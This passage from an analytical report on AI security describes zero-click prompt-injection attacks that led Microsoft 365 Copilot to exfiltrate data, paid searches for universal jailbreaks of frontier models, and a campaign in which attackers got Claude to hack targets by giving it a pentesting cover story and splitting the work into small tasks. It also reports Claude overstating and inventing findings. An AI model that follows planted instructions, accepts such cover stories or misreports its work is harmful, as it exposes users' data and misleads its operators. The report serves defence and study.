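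Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adjusting their methods to each. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

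A real attacker often can't adapt so freely, because they aren't told why an email failed. But anyone can buy an account with the same assistant, send themselves emails and refine the attack there before using it on a victim.

### Unread emails and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an attractive target because it can search an employee's emails, chats and files. In 2025, the research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) presents it as an example of a wider class of flaws, "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to use private data that the outsider has no right to see.

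On 3 December 2026, the security company Cato Networks disclosed three more ways to do the same thing. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. They are zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, although the victim still has to use Copilot. The email stays in the inbox until an ordinary request leads Copilot to retrieve it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Copilot then follows the hidden instructions and sends data to the attacker's server.

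One chain sent the data out through the address of an image, another through a link to a saved file, and another through code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox, the closed environment where that code runs, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

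An attacker could choose what kind of data to look for and where to send it. Each email exposed whatever its recipient's Copilot could read, which may be a lot in a large company. The threat lasted as long as Copilot could retrieve the email.

Two other flaws in Microsoft's assistants, which The Next Web compared with EchoLeak, follow the same pattern. Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot, and SearchLeak affected Copilot's enterprise search. Both needed one click from the victim. SearchLeak relied partly on types of web flaw that security teams have understood for years, and the planted instructions gave an outsider a new way to use them.

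The pattern suggests that Microsoft has been blocking individual routes for sending data out without solving the underlying problem. A patch can stop an image address from carrying data, but the model may still follow instructions in the next email, and the attacker can look for another route. Cato's researchers take a similar view, saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from alarm, but three new attack chains in one product support the point.

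### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they invited another engineer to interviews at a fake company and sent a coding test that contained malware.

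On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the rest, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, were standard techniques: "None of it required a model". Segal says security experts have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, and far less time asking what attackers could do with the AI tools their victims already use.

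The reported facts don't show that this was a prompt injection. The attackers had taken over an employee's computer, so they may have been able to give the tool orders directly, without planting any text for it to read. The case still shows how useful an internal assistant's permissions are to an intruder. A successful injection would give an outsider some of the same power without first spending five months getting into employees' computers, as these attackers did.

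### Attempts to bias what assistants recommend

Companies have also tried to influence assistants for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they called AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites offer a button to summarise a page with the visitor's AI assistant. The button's link also contains an instruction telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

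The count covers attempts, many of which may have had no effect. But an instruction that does enter an assistant's memory could bias its advice for months, and the user would have little reason to suspect it. The company influences a preference and doesn't choose the words of an answer, but even this loose control may be enough to sell a product.

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained instructions telling AI systems to review the papers favourably. The authors had hidden the text from human readers by using white lettering or tiny type.

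Greshake and colleagues had anticipated both kinds of manipulation. They warned that search assistants could show undisclosed advertising, hide particular sources or summarize documents falsely. Users would struggle to notice a false summary, they added, when the original was long or in a foreign language.

### Training the model or limiting its powers

One defence is to train the model to distinguish the user's request from instructions in the material it reads. This protects every task at once, adds little computation when the model runs and doesn't restrict what an assistant can do. The low success rates of attacks on the best models in recent contests suggest that it helps a lot. But it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The searches in *Claudini* broke Meta's specially trained model in all 50 tests, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated several defences that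 had looked nearly perfect.

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the attacker's instructions and to limit what it can do. A company might let an assistant read email but not send it, restrict the addresses it can write to, or require a person to approve each transfer. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these rules, so the attacker's text can't change them.

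*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents but has no tools, so it can only extract information such as a date or an address. The software records where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action. For instance, a rule can stop the program from sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email. With these guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

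That is a modest drawback for an assistant that handles company files. Writing the rules is harder, because a permission dangerous in one task may be essential in another. Progent, another permission system, lets the rules change in response to the user's prompts, while Conseca divides the work between two agents. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that such proposals are hard to compare because they share no formal definition of security.

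They suggest borrowing one from cryptography. In their framework, an attacker with stated powers, such as adding text to the model's context, plays a game against the system and wins if the result breaks a condition φ. The condition can combine separate requirements:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ might require the result to be helpful, φ₂ might require it to be harmless, and ∧ means that both must hold. Designers can then assign each requirement to a different component and reason about each one separately. The system must also work as intended when nobody is attacking it, which Villa and colleagues call completeness. This rules out an agent that is safe only because it never does anything. But the framework takes φ as given, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define what counts as a correct or useful answer.

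That gap limits permission systems too. They work well for stopping a file from going to the wrong address, because software can check an address. They do little against a false passage in a database or a biased recommendation, where the assistant takes no forbidden action but gives the user a wrong answer. Training the model to ignore planted orders doesn't solve this either, because the text may contain no order. More direct protections are controlling who can add documents, comparing several independent sources and showing users where an answer came from.

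For agents that can send data or spend money, strict permissions should come first. Training is a second layer that reduces how often those permissions have to stop an attack. The permissions also have to work in practice, and Copilot's sandbox, a defence of this kind, still let data out.

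## What it costs to jailbreak guarded frontier models in 2026

People who want a forbidden answer for themselves can type the request directly, but on a commercial service they have to get past the company's filters as well as the model's trained refusals. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for the flagship models of four companies. It was tens of dollars for the least resistant model, and FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for the two most resistant.

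### How FAR.AI searched

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the blocks because companies tend to patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. Each attack starts with one of 23 blocks that carry the harmful request, and may add others that support the request, change its format or follow up on the answer. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500.

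The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), with 72 requests in each. Half were plainly harmful, and the other half, which outside specialists reviewed, asked for technical details with little legitimate use. A jailbreak counted as universal if the same combination worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half.

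An AI judge passed a reply only if it complied, answered the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. This is much stricter than looking for refusal phrases. People also labelled 600 replies. Of these, the judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the counts below are more likely too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
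|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About one in 16 random combinations of building blocks worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. Of the expert's combinations, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. The expert mainly left out weak building blocks and reused strong ones. The same domains were easiest for both the expert and random search, so the expert exploited the same weaknesses in fewer attempts and didn't uncover new ones.

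### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to pay to check that it is reliable. For that attacker, the team made a separate estimate in each domain:

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (V ÷ W) × R

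- c is the average price of a query.
- The bracket is the average number of queries per combination. The attacker tries every combination on 8 requests and extends the test to 103 for the share s that do well.
- V is the number of combinations in the test and W is the number likely to pass both stages, so V ÷ W is how many the attacker expects to go through before finding one that works.
- R is at least 1. It raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the search has then found fewer separate weaknesses.

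Suppose a query costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first stage, one in 50 is universal and R is 1.5. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, so the total cost is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $131. An attacker who ran all 103 queries on every combination would pay about $773.

Random search found universal jailbreaks for $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where it found none on any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 is enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain, which doesn't fit the biology result.

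The formula includes only the price of queries, not the work of building the toolkit or the chance that a company will notice hundreds of requests about chemical weapons and close the account.

The $14,200 figure is best treated as a rough minimum, because it comes from searches with no successes. In that case W is zero and the formula gives no answer, so Timm and colleagues replaced W with 3. This follows a standard statistical rule that if 1,000 random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A rate near that limit would still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the 100 million combinations. The figure is also the same for every model where the search failed, although the formula depends on each model's query price, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is better defended.

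This minimum applies only to this kind of search. The leaderboard used fixed attacks and left out methods that adjust to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues consider those methods more effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run across the whole test.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to break a model, using both known attacks and new ones they find. In the December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second more than seven hours. The team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so part of this 40-fold increase may reflect the difference between reusing an attack and finding one.

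The time also depended on the subject of the request and the company that made the model. On one model, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. The team jailbroke every model it tested.

Davies attributes the progress more to companies' spending on safeguards than to smarter models. In a public attack contest, models' general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks.

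The dollar value of an expert's time is uncertain, but at an illustrative rate of $500 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $3,500, a quarter of the leaderboard's minimum for its strongest models. The two tests covered different models, so this figure doesn't estimate the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5, but it suggests that expert work could cost much less than a long random search.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was far easier to break. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked it through DeepSeek's own API. It refused every harmful request they made directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest had been posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft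 harmful requests for the leaderboard.

### Reported breaks and newer models

People have also jailbroken the strongest models outside these tests. Someone got past Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattack help within days of its launch in June 2026 (Schneier, 2026). The US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak, which Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

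Anthropic had made the model available worldwide again by 3 July, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). FAR.AI searched this restored version for universal jailbreaks, so it would have missed a narrow jailbreak like the one Anthropic described, even though that one was apparently serious enough to get the model withdrawn.

The leaderboard's attacks also failed against GPT-5.6 Sol. But by 3 August, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI.

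In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have a method that works on every model. The other reports concern particular models and subjects, so they don't support such a broad claim. Testing it would require running a fixed set of requests repeatedly on each model and checking the answers, as in FAR.AI's experiments.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for some models released in the autumn, which the July leaderboard results don't cover. In November 2026, it reported that a single jailbreak attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

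If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 attempts on Gemini or 50 on GPT. Real attempts probably aren't independent, and one harmful answer is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak. These success rates can't be converted into leaderboard prices, but they show that attackers can still get past both models' safeguards.

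### How layered filters raise the price

In a layered system, one filter may screen the request before the model receives it, monitors may track the model's reasoning or internal activations, and another filter may screen the answer. An attack has to get past all of them in the same attempt. If three checks each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a disguise that fools one text filter may fool another. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of checks.

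Their data gives some support for filters outside the model. They sent each harmful request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model answered. The table shows these rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, next to the cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked in advance | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked in advance | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost |
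|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosive | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Biology is the only domain where these two companies blocked most requests in advance, and the only one where random search failed. A partial filter may add little protection, since chemistry was Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak even though its system blocked 39% of the plain requests. OpenAI's system blocked only about 1% of chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol answered, yet no universal jailbreak worked in that domain, so other safeguards must have stopped the attacks.

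Measurement error could explain part of the biology result. The judge missed a third of the real successes in that domain, so a jailbreak that worked on every request might score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole result, because ten of the expert's combinations reached the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has used filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which apply written rules about harmful content. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks against the company's deployed classifier for biological weapons on three Claude models. Most hardly ever got through. Some elaborate disguises got through 52% to 92% of the time, but the model then lost about a third of its accuracy on science questions. One automated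 attack got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

This test used only 25 harmful requests, and it counted whether the classifier blocked the exchange, not whether the model gave a harmful answer. But the researchers work at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how weak its filters are. Their results help explain how a model can resist every fixed attack on the leaderboard and still be vulnerable to an attacker with the skill and money to search for inputs that get past its filters.

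Strong filters also interfere with legitimate work. On Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has a better way to restrict access to trusted users. The leaderboard doesn't penalize blocking legitimate work, so a model could earn a top score by refusing far too many requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

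### What a jailbroken model can still do

A model that stops refusing may still give bad answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a jailbreak costs. Grading bomb instructions is difficult, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. They then jailbroke the models and calculated:

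tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%. Jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake.

Researchers testing Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded maths problems to be about dangerous things such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse them. To check that the strange wording wasn't causing errors, they also wrote versions about harmless things such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

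Jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced the models' accuracy by very different amounts. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only slightly. Methods in which another AI rewrites the prompt, such as TAP, reduced it much more, with a 92% drop in maths in the worst case. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses on newer models, and in their tests more capable models did lose less accuracy. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five science tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning. Many of these jailbreaks encode the request, and stronger models are better at decoding it.

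The two studies aren't directly comparable. The 2026 jailbreaks all used fixed templates, so they left out the AI rewriting that was so effective in 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

Most of the evidence that jailbreaking only slightly reduces a model's performance comes from multiple-choice questions. Across the models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology and by 21.8% on one that requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals fell by 40% on average. The loss could therefore be larger on long projects.

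When the jailbreak tax is small, a jailbreak gives the attacker roughly the same control as any customer, but on forbidden subjects too. How useful this is depends partly on reliability. If a project needs ten answers and the jailbreak works on 75% of requests, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. At 99.6%, the success rate of two of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is about 96%. An attacker can rephrase the requests that fail, although some may never work.

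The answers also have to be correct, but FAR.AI checked their relevance and detail, not their accuracy. Novices need the help more than experts do, but may be less able to spot a wrong step in a procedure.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

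These closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's July draft. The fourth was how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak, which is mostly what FAR.AI's dollar figures measure. A cheap jailbreak can be less severe than an expensive one. For example, a $58 jailbreak of a model that only repeats textbook chemistry would be less serious than a $10,000 jailbreak of one that can design new weapons.

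Anthropic's draft adds up the scores to give one of five levels, each several times more serious than the last. The score for added capability falls if only some of the model's output is right and it takes an expert to tell which. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

### How quickly companies can fix a jailbreak

A company that hosts its own model can change the filters for every customer at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They don't give a typical repair time, but they want an independent organisation to collect reports and publish how long each fix takes.

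Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

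Even known jailbreaks can still work after a model is upgraded. The public jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already worked on an earlier version, and DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own service. Fixes can also be limited to one domain. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert combinations that worked in biology fell from ten to zero, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

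Openly released models are harder to fix. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without those filters, and a later patch won't change the copies they already have.

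## A spying campaign run through an ordinary account

In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. They used customer accounts for Claude Code, a commercial product in which Claude writes and runs software, and hadn't stolen or altered the model. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

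### How the group got Claude to help

Claude's safety training should make it refuse to attack a stranger's network. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Real testers make similar requests, so the story was plausible, and Claude couldn't check it.

The group also hid the purpose of its work by using software that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress that the group spread these tasks over many accounts and hid where its traffic came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

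A model judges a request by its context, and here the attackers controlled most of the context. All the sessions together would have looked like a break-in, but each instance received only its own task and a cover story. The attackers needed no adversarial strings or surrogate model. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests Claude refused, so the method's reliability is unknown.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find security weaknesses should be flagged instantly. That would also flag the many security workers who look for weaknesses in order to fix them, so a flag would be useful only with other evidence.

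### What Claude did and where people decided

An operator gave Claude a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, used them to reach other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. It also kept notes that let another operator take over. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and none of the attack techniques was new.

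The operators decided when to move from exploration to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In its announcement, Anthropic estimates that they made four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

| Work | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

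Anthropic attributes 80% to 90% of the tactical work to Claude, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but hasn't published the calculation. In the two examples, people account for only about 3% to 5% of the time, if their shortest time is paired with Claude's shortest and their longest with Claude's longest. So the 80% to 90% estimate must measure something other than time, or include work that the examples leave out.

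The 90% figure also seems to exclude building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people built it and that this was the hardest part. Klein estimated that without Claude the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. Graham described Claude as doing the work of ten people under one operator, which is roughly the 90% estimate restated as a number of people.

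Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes, and VentureBeat put the number at four, or about 13% of the targets. This success rate is weak evidence of how well the group controlled Claude, because a target with good defences could have stopped an attack even when Claude was cooperating fully.

### How much control the attackers had

The operators had about as much control over Claude as a manager has over a contractor. They chose the targets, set the tasks and approved the important steps, but left most of the methods to the model. Once Claude accepted the cover story, they could direct it with ordinary instructions, so they didn't need to force it to produce exact words.

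The operators had to check Claude's results, though, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Ordinary users get invented answers too, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the deception caused these errors or that Claude was resisting.

The group controlled Claude only in its own sessions, and other customers' use of the model was unaffected. Its control was also brief. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent ten days investigating and closing accounts as it found them. Some accounts could have worked for as long as 24 days.

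Closing the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude but didn't undo the break-ins. The group could keep its framework and the stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had already passed its access to victims' systems to other teams.

Anthropic hasn't published the campaign's cost. A cover story, unlike FAR.AI's long searches for universal jailbreaks, costs almost nothing, so GTG-1002's main expenses were probably skilled labour and the network it used to hide.

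### Doubts about the evidence

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attackers. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let independent researchers test the published account.

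Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted much more detail. She said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, and how often people had to intervene.

Several academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted that the attack was as autonomous as claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought the critics were missing the importance of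 an AI coordinating them.

Anthropic invited some of this criticism with its wording. Its announcement described an attack carried out "without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The announcement also said at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

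The public evidence linking the campaign to China is circumstantial. Anthropic cites the hidden network, targets that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and operators who worked Chinese office hours and took Chinese holidays off.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own system, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. That is possible, but it fits poorly with their efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation is that they used Claude because it was better than what they had at home. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, since Graham went on to argue for restricting the sale of advanced chips to China.

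Without Anthropic's logs, we can't know exactly how much of the work Claude did. The exact share matters less for the question of control, because the group would have got a great deal from Claude even if the true figure were nearer 50%. The sceptics mostly dispute how independently Claude worked and how new the methods were, and few of their objections are about whether the hackers got useful work from it.

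### Similar campaigns in 2026

Other companies saw nothing quite like this campaign at first. In February 2026, Google had found no state group using its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack, CyberScoop reported. Google's John Hultquist suggested that some spies may not want an AI agent's speed if it makes them easier to detect. One China-based group used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and develop technical capabilities for its break-ins, but the model refused its attempts to create prohibited capabilities, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

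By September, Google had reported a closer match, although the suspected attacker was a criminal rather than a state. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

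The same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several more campaigns that Anthropic had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build itself. The table shows three of the campaigns.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
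|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Stole email records from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Got into systems or took data at 3 or more |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |

The Russian group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, so this made detection less useful.

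People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these campaigns, as they had in 2025. In several of the most damaging cases, a person directed every step. Giving the AI more autonomy made attacks cheaper and let one person handle more victims, but it didn't determine how much harm each attack did.

These are the most striking cases Anthropic found, and most misuse is simpler. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts and found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware, while only 6.5% had used it to help move through a network they had already entered.

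### Attackers using other people's accounts

Closing accounts works less well against attackers who use stolen ones. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to access a model, with the use billed to the customer. The activist's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

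Black-market prices for stolen AI access more than doubled in 2026, according to a Google finding reported in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The higher prices show growing demand, but they also make it more expensive to replace a closed account.

One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing. This prompt injection made the system reveal its keys for several companies' models. The attacker then used the keys to prompt those models while continuing to attack the vendor and other targets. A follow-up campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

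Anthropic found no cyberattacks run on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to help with them. This finding is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how hard successful misuse is to spot, since people had jailbroken Fable 5 for cyberattack help within days of its launch.

### What the provider could see and stop

GTG-1002 got valuable work out of a closed model without stealing it, so keeping the weights secret didn't prevent the misuse. But it did let Anthropic notice the misuse, because every request passed through Anthropic's systems. Automated detection and then human investigators could connect tasks that looked harmless individually but were spread across instances of Claude. Anthropic could then close the accounts, warn the victims and improve its filters. It couldn't have done any of this if the group had been running a stolen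 copy on its own computers.

Monitoring still came too late for the first victims. Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the 2025 campaign, and some of the break-ins it described in 2026 took only two or three hours. Detection that slow can shorten a long campaign, but it can't stop a theft that takes only hours.

It is also unclear how often monitoring works, because Anthropic and Google can report only the misuse they catch. Mishcon de Reya points out that the most careful groups may avoid both companies and run openly released models themselves. The known cases could therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless, or who needed a closed model's abilities enough to risk being watched.

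## What access to the model's internals adds

With its own copy of Claude, GTG-1002 could also have retrained the model or changed its internal state as it ran, neither of which is possible through an ordinary account.

Safety researchers use the same kind of access in tests. When a small internal change stops a model from refusing, they often conclude that its safety training is fragile. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that such tests reveal much less about attackers who can only send text, because the change puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce.

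### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding the same vector at every token position in a chosen layer of the network:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; Θ) + λv

- r̃ᵢ is the steered activation at position i in the chosen layer.
- F is the model's ordinary calculation, which uses the current token sᵢ, the steered activations at earlier positions and the weights Θ.
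- v is the steering vector, a direction that corresponds to some property, such as refusal.
- λ (lambda) sets the strength of the push. A negative value pushes the opposite way.

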